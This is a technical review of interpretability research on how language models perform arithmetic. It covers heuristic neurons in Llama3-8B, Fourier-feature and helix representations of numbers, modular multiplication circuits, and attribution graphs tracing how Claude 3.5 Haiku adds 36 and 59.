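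### The circuit in Llama3-8B

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) searched for arithmetic circuits at the level of single neurons in four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Each prompt had four tokens, such as "226 − 68 =", and the model had to answer in one token. For each operation, they used 100 prompts to find the circuit and another 100 to test it. The model already answered all 200 correctly.

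They ran the model on a prompt with answer $r$, and on a random second prompt, such as 21 + 17 =, with answer $r'$. Then they patched one attention head or MLP layer at a time with its activation from the second prompt. The measure of the effect, which comes from Stolfo and colleagues, is

$$E(r,r')=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')}+\frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right)-1,$$

where $P$ is a token's probability before the patch and $P^*$ its probability afterwards. Suppose a patch lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of the other answer from 0.01 to 0.03. The two fractions are 3 and 2, so the effect is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5.

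Only a few attention heads had much effect. In Llama3-8B, three of them are used for all four operations. One copies the first number to the last position, one copies the operator, and one copies the second number. Before that, neurons in the first MLP add facts about each number separately, such as whether it is above 100 or ends in 8. Because each number is a single token, the heads don't collect pairs of digits as heads in the small transformers do.

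To test the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the output of every component outside it with that component's average over all arithmetic prompts. They measured how much of the model's behaviour survived, which they call faithfulness:

$$F(\mathbf{c})=\frac{NL(\mathbf{c})-NL(\emptyset)}{NL(\mathbf{M})-NL(\emptyset)}.$$

Here $NL$ is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit, $\mathbf{c}$ is the circuit, $\mathbf{M}$ is the whole model, and $\emptyset$ is the model with every component's output replaced by its average. For a circuit that combines the heads for all four operations, faithfulness averaged 0.96. Nikankin and colleagues take this to mean that the circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance. But the formula compares logits and doesn't count correct answers. If the correct answer has a logit of 24 and some other number has 25, $NL$ is 0.96 even though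 the model's answer is wrong. At this stage the circuit also includes every MLP layer in the model, along with a small share of the attention heads.

The separate circuits show that multiplication is different from the other operations.

| Operation (Llama3-8B) | Attention heads in the circuit | Faithfulness | Accuracy of the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 0.97 | 97% |
| Subtraction | 6 | 0.98 | 96% |
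| Multiplication | 20 | 0.90 | 84% |
| Division | 6 | 0.96 | 92% |

Multiplication needs more than three times as many heads and still has the lowest faithfulness. The paper explains what the three shared heads do, but not what the other seventeen do.

Nikankin and colleagues then trained a linear probe at each layer and position to pick the correct answer out of 1,000 possible ones. Probes succeeded only at the last position, starting at about layer 16 of 32, where the copied numbers arrive. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) put this point slightly later in the same model, at layer 19, where their probe first got more than half of the answers right.

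Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the MLPs from layer 16 onwards write the answer, reasoning that the circuit contains nothing else in those layers. This isn't quite true of multiplication, since five of the twenty attention heads they list for that circuit are in layers 17 to 22. Attention may therefore still be bringing in information while the MLPs are writing the answer.

### Neurons that follow simple rules

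Patching individual neurons showed that most neurons in these later layers hardly matter. About 200 per layer (1.5%) are enough for high faithfulness when the others are held at their average values, which comes to about 3,200 neurons for each operation. The sets for different operations overlap only partly.

To see what a neuron does, Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activation for every pair of numbers and looked up which number tokens its output favours. Many of the plots show a simple pattern. For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron in layer 24 fires because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. The researchers call such a rule a heuristic. Other heuristic neurons respond to a remainder, such as when the result is divisible by 5, to a digit pattern, such as a 6 in the tens place, or to two equal numbers. Some respond to only one of the two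 numbers and seem to prepare information for later layers instead of favouring particular answers.

An automatic procedure then labeled the neurons. For each neuron and rule, it took the $k$ prompts to which the neuron responded most strongly, where $k$ is the number of prompts that fit the rule. If at least 60% of these $k$ prompts fit the rule, the neuron got that rule's label. A neuron could have several labels, and 91% of the top neurons got at least one.

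This figure is less informative than it seems for multiplication, because about three quarters of all products are even. Among 100 typical products, 75 are even and 25 are odd, so a neuron's 75 strongest responses must include at least 50 even products, or 67%. By the published procedure, every multiplication neuron should therefore count as a detector of even results, including one that responds most strongly to odd results. Nikankin and colleagues show one multiplication neuron that matched no rule, so their code presumably differs from this description. But Naganna and colleagues, who used the same method, labelled all 733 of their multiplication neurons in Llama-3-8B, compared with 594 out of 784 for addition.

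### An illustration with 12 × 13

Two neurons that Nikankin and colleagues list for multiplication can illustrate how the rules could produce an answer, although the paper doesn't trace a product from start to finish.

For 12 × 13, a neuron in layer 30 should fire because one of the factors is divisible by 13. The ten number tokens it promotes most, including 585, 936 and 364, are all multiples of 13. A neuron in layer 21 should fire because the product lies between 150 and 180, and 156 is among the ten number tokens it promotes most. We can add an imaginary third neuron for results that end in 6 and suppose that each neuron adds 1 to the logit of every number that fits its rule.

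| Candidate | Divisible by 13 | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 6 | Total added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 169 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 176 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 286 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 157 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The correct answer gets the highest logit although no neuron singles it out. A lead of 1 in the logits makes 156 only 2.7 times as probable as 169, so the model needs many more neurons to give 156 a high probability. Real neurons are also less tidy, and the one in layer 21 boosts 17 and 785 as well, which are far outside its range.

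A neuron can detect that a product lies between 150 and 180 without the product being computed first. The condition is equivalent to $\log a+\log b$ lying between $\log 150$ and $\log 180$, so the neuron only has to add a contribution from each factor. Divisibility by 13 is even easier to detect because 13 is prime, so the product is divisible by it only if one of the factors is. Both rules suit an MLP that has just received the two numbers from separate attention heads. The last digit is harder, since it depends on the combination of the factors' last digits. Nobody seems to have checked whether Llama's neurons work this way.

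### Removing the neurons

To test whether the labels predict what happens when neurons are removed, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons with a given label to zero. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems that fit the label's rule, and by less on other problems. They attribute the modest drop to neurons that miss some of the cases their rule covers, and to other rules that still support the answer.

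In a second test, they removed the neurons whose rules fit a given problem, one problem at a time. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of heuristic neurons whose rules didn't fit. They repeated the test on versions of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, from step 23,000 to the final step 143,000. Removing 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every version, so the model probably didn't start with another method and replace it later.

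These removals are better evidence than the labels alone because they show that the rules predict which problems will fail. They don't rule out an orderly procedure made of the same neurons, though, because it would break in the same way.

The model's mistakes don't appear to come from a lack of rules. In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect problems, the incorrect ones had more fitting neurons on average, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support. The larger Llama3-70B gets 99% of the multiplications right, against 84% for Llama3-8B, 46% for GPT-J and 27% for Pythia-6.9B. The removal tests also work on Llama3-70B, and more clearly than on GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

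### Answers of one token

The main limit of these experiments is that they used only factors up to 300 and answers that fit into one token. The largest single-token number is about 1,000 in the Llama 3 models and 520 in the other two, so even 47 × 36 = 1692 is too big. Under the same restriction, Naganna and colleagues had only 2,520 multiplication problems available, compared with at least 20,000 correctly answered problems for each of the other operations. None of the experiments tested products that the model writes over several tokens, where the first token can depend on carries from later digits.

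The same rules probably couldn't cover long products. If each neuron covered a range of 30 numbers, spanning the products of two four-digit numbers would take more than three million neurons, and Llama3-8B has only about 460,000 MLP neurons in total. Neurons with wider ranges could still determine the first few digits, but not the middle ones. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models with single-digit tokens might work differently.

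### The same problem in words and code

If these neurons do arithmetic, they should be active whatever format the problem is in. Naganna and colleagues tested this with symbols, Python code and word problems in three Llama 3 models. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and found a compact set that was important in all three formats. When they replaced the activations of the other neurons in the later layers with average values, this shared set preserved most of the signal for the correct answer, though multiplication needed a larger set than addition did.

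Format had a surprisingly large effect on accuracy in multiplication.

| Model | Symbols | Python code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

A model that fails a multiplication problem in one format may still be able to solve it. Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model got right in code or words but wrong in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations at the last position from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected 80–85% of the multiplication errors and over 97% of the addition and subtraction errors. Copying randomly chosen neurons' activations corrected almost none.

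They conclude that the failures come from different activation states of one shared circuit. The copying test supports this less strongly than it appears from the figures. The copied neurons are in the layers that produce the answer, so their activations from a successful run already contain much of the answer. Copying them into a failed run could well correct the output even if that run had used quite different neurons.

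The shared neurons don't always get the same labels in each format either. In Llama-3-8B, only 20.1% of the shared multiplication neurons had identical labels in all three formats, though chance would give 2.4%. A more lenient measure of overlap gave 0.76, compared with 0.57 by chance. This chance level is far higher than the one for addition, probably because of catch-all labels such as "even results".

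In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 open models addition and subtraction problems in digits, such as 44 + 22, and the same problems written out in English, Spanish and Italian. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% in English and 6.8% in Italian. About a quarter of the most important neurons were the same for digits and English words, and the overlap with digits was smaller for Spanish and Italian. Models with more overlap did better on the English problems.

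The two results are probably compatible. Naganna and colleagues identified their neurons from problems the model gets right, and their word problems presumably kept the numbers as digits. De Varda and colleagues changed the numbers themselves and included the failures. (Stolfo and colleagues had found more overlap in one layer of GPT-J, where half of the 400 most important neurons were the same for digits and number words, but only with numbers up to 20.)

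### Separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds

Baeumel and colleagues found more order in the same kind of model. As described earlier, they could change only the units digit of a sum by copying the activations of one group of neurons. They found each group by looking for neurons whose activations distinguish the possible digit pairs in one column. For example, a neuron belongs to the units group if it responds similarly to 157 + 431 and 237 + 361, which both have 7 + 1 in the units column.

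In Llama 3 8B, copying the units group produced exactly the intended change in 51% of additions, compared with 33% for the tens group and 68.5% for the hundreds group. The rates in Llama 3 70B were about half as high. On average, about 60% of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of these groups, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.5%. The selection criteria explain at least some of the difference, since a neuron can respond to a digit pair without influencing the answer much.

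None of these problems involved a carry, so Baeumel and colleagues then copied the units group from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231 = 578. If this had also transferred the carry, the answer should have moved towards 582. It moved mainly towards 572, which suggests that the network handles carries elsewhere.

They also suggest that their findings are compatible with heuristic neurons, because many heuristics could be pieces of a digit-by-digit calculation. Their evidence is a small, informal look at the highest-scoring neurons, in which they found one for even results in the units group and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group.

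Baeumel and colleagues tested only addition and subtraction, and their experiment wouldn't transfer easily to multiplication. In a sum without carries, changing the units digit of one number changes only the units digit of the answer. But going from 12 × 13 = 156 to 13 × 13 = 169 changes the tens digit too, even without a carry, because each digit of one factor is multiplied by every digit of the other. A model could still have a separate circuit for the units digit of the answer, but a circuit for the tens digit would also need information from the units digits of the factors.

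### Can a set of heuristics be an algorithm?

Nikankin and colleagues place their account somewhere between memorizing answers and running a robust algorithm, but heuristics and algorithms may not exclude each other. A model could, for example, have 31 neurons, one for each possible remainder after division by 7, by 11 and by 13. The remainders of a product follow from those of its factors, so for 12 × 13 the neurons for remainders 2, 2 and 0 would fire. If each adds 1 to the logit of every number with its remainder, 156 gets 3 and every other number from 0 to 1,000 gets at most 2. This follows from the Chinese remainder theorem, because 7 × 11 × 13 = 1001. Together, these ordinary remainder heuristics would correctly answer every multiplication whose product is in that range.

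In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) studied small networks of one to four layers that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed $n$. Each neuron responds to a loose set of possible answers that includes the right one, and the right answer is the only one the sets reliably share. They prove, for an idealised version, that a number of distinct wave patterns proportional to $\log n$ is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the others. Earlier researchers described several different algorithms from such neurons, but McCracken and colleagues argue that these are all versions of one.

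So a list of simple neurons can't show that a model has no algorithm. De Varda and colleagues similarly say of their own circuits that knowing which units a model uses doesn't reveal what they compute. But McCracken and colleagues' networks learned a single task, and nobody has shown that Llama's rules combine as neatly. Llama3-8B gets 16% of these short multiplications wrong, and its neurons miss some cases they should cover, so its rules are at best an unreliable version of such a scheme.

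Longer products would separate the possibilities better. In principle, 119 remainder neurons, for the primes from 7 to 29, could identify any product of two four-digit numbers. But a model doesn't have a separate token for every eight-digit number, so it couldn't pick the answer by adding up logits as in the example. It would have to convert the remainders into decimal digits, which is much harder and isn't needed when the whole answer is one token.

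## How open models represent numbers

A neuron can respond to even numbers, or to numbers between 150 and 180, only if the residual stream contains that information in a form the neuron can detect. In many open models, the residual stream vectors encode numbers partly as waves, known as Fourier features. These features suit addition very well, but the evidence that models also use them to multiply is much weaker.

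### One number on four circles

Picture a dial with ten marks and a hand that moves by one mark each time you count up by one. By the time you reach 47, the hand has gone round four times and points at the 7. This dial has a period of 10. For any period $T$, the position of a number $a$ on the dial is

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right),$$

and these two values are the number's Fourier features for that period. For 47 they are as follows.

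| Period | Turns made by 47 | Angle after the last full turn | Cosine | Sine | Other numbers in the same position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.5 | 180° | −1 | 0 | All odd numbers |
| 5 | 9.4 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 | 2, 7, 12, 17 … |
| 10 | 4.7 | 252° | −0.31 | −0.95 | 7, 17, 27, 37 … |
| 100 | 0.47 | 169° | −0.98 | 0.19 | 147, 247, 347 … |

The circle with period 10 already determines the last digit, but the circles with periods 2 and 5 make neighbouring digits easier to tell apart when the vectors are noisy. For example, 7 and 8 are only 36° apart with period 10, but 72° apart with period 5 and on opposite sides with period 2. The pentagonal prism in Bai and colleagues' small network combines periods 2 and 5. With period 100, one step is only 3.6°, so this circle mainly gives a rough idea of the number's size.

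### Fast and slow waves in GPT-2-XL

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an open OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260, after which it got 99.7% of new problems right. They converted the output of each attention layer and MLP into logits for all the numbers up to 520, and split the resulting curves into waves.

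For 15 + 93 = 108, the MLP in layer 33 favours all even numbers. The attention in layer 40 favours numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 and by 10. Waves with long periods favour numbers near 108. The five strongest waves in the final logits add up to a curve that peaks at 108.

To test whether the model relies on these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of the layers' outputs. They counted waves with a period above about 10 as slow. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to the following values.

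| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

When the slow waves from the MLPs were removed, the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. When the fast waves from attention were removed, its errors were smaller than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly determines the last digit. But the MLPs must also contribute to the last digit, because removing their fast waves does little damage on its own and a lot when the fast waves from attention are removed too.

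The waves come from ordinary pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained the smaller GPT-2 on addition from scratch, it reached only 54% accuracy. It reached 100% in all five runs when they gave it the pretrained model's number embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer).

They also examined the addition errors of production models whose activations they couldn't read. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got a sum wrong, the error was always a multiple of 10. The same was true of 87% of the errors of Google's PaLM-2 and 93% of those of GPT-J, in which they had found Fourier features. They therefore hypothesise that the closed models use Fourier features too.

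An error that is a multiple of 10 only means that the last digit is right. A model that adds column by column and sometimes drops a carry would make the same errors. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested this explanation on GPT-J, whose wrong numerical answers were 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. If dropped carries caused the low answers, low answers should be more common when the units digits add up to ten or more, but they weren't. Without a similar check on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, their errors are weak evidence of which method they use.

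### A helix that turns

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They described the vector at a number's position by a formula with nine terms,

$$h_a=C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top},$$

where the periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100 and $C$ is a matrix that they fitted to the model's activations. The first term grows steadily while the others go round in circles. A point that moves like this traces a helix.

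The researchers then tested the formula by patching. For example, while the model is computing 12 + 36, they replace the vector at the position of the 12 with the one the formula gives for 47, and measure how much the logit of 83 rises. In GPT-J, the logit rose by up to 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 when they used the other number's real vector. It rose by 6.13 when they used principal component analysis, a general-purpose way to summarize the activations, with the same number of dimensions. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula doesn't work just because it is flexible enough to fit anything.

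The helix suits addition because adding a number means turning each circle by a fixed angle. With period 10, 47 is at 0.7 of a turn and 36 at 0.6. Together they make 1.3 turns, which ends at 0.3, and 83 does end in 3. Nothing has to carry the 1 to the tens column, since the circle with period 100 gets from 0.47 and 0.36 to 0.83 by itself. A network can turn a circle with the identity

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$$

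and its counterpart for the sine. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks.

A model could also place the numbers on a straight line and add lengths, but that would require great precision. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors with an $R^2$ of 0.997. Adding along this line gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself gets more than 80% right.

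In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. A few late heads also output the sum's helix, but they get it from earlier MLPs. The heads in GPT-2-XL could likewise be passing on a last digit that MLPs had already computed, which may explain why attention seemed to determine that digit.

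The account has two gaps. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find the step that multiplies the cosines and sines, so the trigonometric identity remains their guess about how the model rotates the circles. And the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, although Llama is by far the most accurate of the three, at 98%. They suspect it also uses other methods. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) provides some evidence for circles in Llama. On questions such as what time it is four hours after 18:00, the outputs of six neurons with period 5 combine into a vector that points roughly to the sum's remainder after division by 5.

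### The evidence for multiplication

Kantamneni and Tegmark list multiplication among the tasks for which the helix is "causally relevant", and *Close enough?* repeats this claim in its review of earlier work. The result comes from a single task in GPT-J, multiplying an even number from 0 to 98 by 1.5. The table shows the largest rise in the correct answer's logit when different versions of the number's vector replace the original.

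| Version of the vector | $a+b$ | $a\times 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Real vector | 8.34 | 7.86 |
| PCA | 6.13 | 6.65 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 5.16 |
| Circles without the straight line | 6.83 | 4.85 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 4.84 |

The helix is clearly the best of the four approximations for addition, but for multiplication by 1.5, PCA does better and the helix barely beats a polynomial with no periodic terms. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the model may use additional structure for this task.

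The task is also a very limited kind of multiplication. Since the second factor never changes, the model only has to add half of the number to itself. The test covers only how GPT-J represents the number it starts from, so it doesn't show whether the product ends up on a helix, or how it would get there.

Zhou and colleagues also trained GPT-2-XL to multiply, with products up to 10,000. It reached 74.6% accuracy, and its logits again showed strong waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10. Together, these five periods can form any pattern that repeats every ten numbers, so the layers seem to favour answers by their last digit. But GPT-2-XL uses more than one token for numbers above 520, so the waves may describe only part of the product. Zhou and colleagues didn't filter out the waves in this experiment, so it's unclear whether the model relies on them.

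*Convergent Evolution* (2026), by the same four researchers and Mikhail Belkin, explains why strong waves are weak evidence without such a test. The researchers trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. Both networks' number embeddings had strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10, and the wave with period 10 was stronger in the LSTM. But on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect), a linear probe for the last digit scored 85 on the transformer and no better than chance on the LSTM. The same waves appear even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

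A strong wave with period 10 means that the average vectors for the ten last digits differ. But if the vectors for numbers with the same last digit vary enough, the ten groups can overlap too much for any linear probe to separate. Fu and colleagues include their own 2024 paper among the studies that inferred too much from waves. The filtering experiments are still valid evidence for addition, but for multiplication the waves are the only evidence.

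Pretrained transformers do at least have usable remainders. Fu and colleagues could read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. (*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) also found wave-like number representations across the layers of six models from three families.)

### The last digit of 7 × 8

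Rotating a circle of numbers by a fixed angle can add but can't multiply. On the circle with period 10, adding 6 moves every last digit by the same amount, so different digits stay apart. Multiplying by 6 moves digits by different amounts and puts some of them in the same place. For example, 2 × 6 and 7 × 6 both end in 2.

Periodic features nevertheless contain enough information to determine the last digit of a product, though nobody has shown that a pretrained model does the following calculation. For 7 × 8, the factors leave remainders of 2 and 3 when divided by 5. The product of these remainders is 6, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, so the last digit must be 1 or 6. Since 8 is even, the product is even, so the last digit is 6. A network with only the even-or-odd information would give wrong answers that are still correctly even or odd. The method needs a table of 25 entries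 for the remainders and one of four for even and odd numbers, whereas the ordinary times table has a hundred.

Multiplication of remainders can also be represented as rotation. For division by 5, the remainders 1, 2, 4 and 3 go on a circle in that order, so that each step doubles the number. (Doubling 3 gives 6, which has remainder 1.) Multiplying by 2 is a quarter turn, and multiplying by 3 is three quarters of a turn. Since 7 has remainder 2 and 8 has remainder 3, the turns for 7 × 8 add up to a full turn, which ends at 1. Only 0 has no place on the circle, because multiplying by 0 sends every number to 0 and no further multiplication can undo that.

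### Factors that cannot be undone

*Multiplication Beyond Groups* examines how a network trained to multiply modulo 165 (3 × 5 × 11) handles factors divisible by 3, 5 or 11. The network was trained on 30% of the 27,225 possible pairs and eventually generalised to the rest. Multiplying by any of these factors maps different inputs to the same result, so no single circle or set of circles can represent all multiplications as rotations.

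The proposed solution is to sort the numbers into classes according to which divisors they share with 165. Using 10 in place of 165 makes this easier to follow and gives the last digit of an ordinary product. The classes are {1, 3, 7, 9}, {2, 4, 6, 8}, {5} and {0}. Within {2, 4, 6, 8}, the number 6 acts as 1, because multiplying by it leaves each last digit unchanged: 2 × 6 = 12, 4 × 6 = 24, 6 × 6 = 36 and 8 × 6 = 48. Each member also has an inverse in the class, and the two multiply to a number ending in 6. The inverse of 2 is 8, while 4 and 6 are their own inverses.

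For 7 × 8, the network would first determine that the last digit of the answer is in {2, 4, 6, 8}. It would then multiply 56 by the partner of each candidate and check whether the result ends in 6. Only the candidate 6 passes, with 56 × 6 = 336. The candidate 4, for example, fails because 56 × 4 = 224. Within a class, the network can do this with rotations, much like the doubling circle above.

The trained network shows several signs of this scheme for 165. Its number embeddings form compact groups that match the classes, and a few waves explain at least 94% of the variation in each of the five larger groups. One head's attention weights change in blocks along the class boundaries, which suggests that the head helps select the class. A formula based on the partners explains 71% to 99% of the variance in the logits.

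The best fit is for a class with only two members, which makes it less impressive, and the worst is for the largest class, with 80. The fits also compare only candidates within the correct class, so they don't test whether the network selects the class in the proposed way.

No interventions support the account so far, and the paper calls its evidence "only correlational". It also doesn't explain how the MLP combines the two factors. An obvious test would be to remove the head that seems to select the class and check whether the wrong answers then come from other classes. Learning the task doesn't require such a head, since a version of the network without attention learned it faster and just as well.

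The theory covers only divisors with no repeated prime factor, which include 10 but not 100 or 1000. Modulo 100, for example, 10 × 10 is 0, and the class that contains 10 has no identity element, meaning a member that leaves the others unchanged when multiplied by them. So even if the theory is right, it doesn't yet extend to the last two digits of a product, or to the final three-digit token that a Llama 3 model has to write.

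### Circles and heuristic neurons

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts research on arithmetic into two camps, one that finds algorithms such as the Clock and one that finds collections of heuristics. The two descriptions may overlap more than that suggests. A neuron's input is a weighted sum of what the residual stream contains, and any weighted sum of a cosine and a sine with the same period is again a single wave:

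$$\alpha\cos\theta+\beta\sin\theta=\rho\cos(\theta-\varphi).$$

A neuron that fires only near the peaks of this wave detects numbers divisible by 5 if the wave has period 5 and peaks at multiples of 5. If the wave has a long period, the neuron detects a range of numbers instead. Nikankin and colleagues used both rules, among others, to label the neurons they studied.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found some direct evidence for this in GPT-J. They modelled the inputs of about 4,600 important neurons, 1% of the total, as straight lines and waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. When they replaced the real inputs with the modelled ones, GPT-J kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real ones.

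Nikankin and colleagues consider Fourier features "only a partial view", because the neurons they found also follow many other rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark agree that some of the neurons shown for Llama3-8B look different from those in GPT-J.

The geometric and heuristic accounts differ on what the late neurons respond to. If the geometric account is right, earlier layers place the answer on a set of circles and the late neurons read it from there. If the heuristic account is complete, each neuron could respond directly to the two original numbers, and any circle for the answer would be the combined output of many such neurons. Removing neurons can't show which account is right, since it would break either mechanism.

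A better experiment would change the circles and leave the neurons alone. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) suggests that such precise changes are possible. For three-digit additions, it found directions in the model's activations that change a single digit of the answer. A direction from one context failed in another, but worked after a suitable rotation, and control versions didn't. (This rotation adapts the direction to a new context. It doesn't move a number around a circle.)

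For multiplication, researchers would first have to find circles for the product, which nobody appears to have done in a pretrained model. They could then take 12 × 13 = 156 and, at the last position in the middle layers, rotate the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 forward by two steps without changing the features that vary more slowly. If the late neurons use the circles, those for results ending in 8 should start firing and the model should answer 158. Both accounts would then describe the same computation, one in terms of the vectors and the other in terms of the neurons that use them. If the model still answered 156 and the same neurons fired as before, those neurons would have to get their input elsewhere, most likely directly from the factors.

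## Tracing arithmetic inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

The closest published look at arithmetic inside a production model is Anthropic's March 2025 study tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Anthropic released this lightweight model in October 2024 and has since released several newer generations. This evidence is about addition, but a developer could use the same method on multiplication.

### From neurons to features

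A single neuron in a large model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons hard to label. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a more readable substitute for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Its units are called features. Each one reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

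$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. Training pushes the transcoder to match the MLPs' outputs while using few features at a time. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, so it misses a fair amount of what the MLPs do.

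To study one prompt, the researchers add the missing part back in as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also fix the attention patterns at the values from Haiku's own run. The patched-up substitute then gives exactly Haiku's output on that prompt, though possibly by a different mechanism. With attention fixed, the input to any feature $t$ is a plain sum of contributions

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

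from earlier features, where $a_s$ is the activation of feature $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ the strength of its connection to $t$. Input tokens and error nodes contribute in a similar way. An attribution graph draws these contributions as arrows. The researchers remove about nine tenths of the nodes, at a cost of roughly 20% of the behaviour explained, and group similar features by hand.

Since the graph describes the substitute model, the researchers test the graph's predictions on Haiku itself. They change the values of a group of features, often by flipping their signs, and check whether other features and the answer respond as predicted.

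The published graphs were selected from the successful cases. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic estimates that analyzing each prompt takes a person a few hours, even when the prompt is only tens of words long.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

The prompt was "calc: 36+59=". To find out what each feature does, Ameisen and colleagues recorded its activation at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and made a square plot of the results. A feature that depends on the size of the sum produces a diagonal band, and one that depends on the last digits of the two numbers produces a regular grid.

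They found two main paths from the numbers to the answer.

| Path | Feature of one number | Lookup feature for the pair | Feature of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | Adding something near 57 | Near 36 plus near 60 | Near 92 |
| Last digit | Adding a number ending in 9 | Ending in 6 plus ending in 9 | Ends in 5 |

The two paths meet in features for sums ending in 95, and Haiku outputs 95. This account includes no step for carrying a 1. If the rough path narrows the sum to between 87 and 96, for instance, only 95 ends in 5, so the tens digit is correct without a carry.

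The model has lookup features because a feature can't detect a sum in one step. A feature's input is a function of the first number plus a function of the second, like the attention outputs in Bai and colleagues' small network. A feature that fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't represent "the sum is 5".

The same argument applies to multiplication, for example to the digits of 47 × 36. A feature that fires for 7 × 6 = 42 and 4 × 3 = 12 must also fire for 7 × 3 = 21 or 4 × 6 = 24, so it can't represent "the product ends in 2". A model that multiplies with features like these would need lookup features too.

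The interventions mostly support the two-path explanation. When the researchers reversed the features for the final 6, the last-digit path collapsed but the rough path stayed mostly intact. Haiku then confidently answered 98, as if it had added the 9 to itself. But reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers. Reversing the rough-size features weakened the rough path and did not change the last digit.

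These interventions concern a single sum, but the connections between features look similar across the whole range of sums. Features for answers ending in 5 receive input from the lookup features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and so on. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

Ameisen and colleagues see this as broadly consistent with the heuristic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in open models. The graph also shows how the heuristics feed into one another. Ameisen's team also regards the two paths as high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method, although some features, such as those for sums that start with a 9, don't follow a periodic pattern.

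### Where else the lookup features appear

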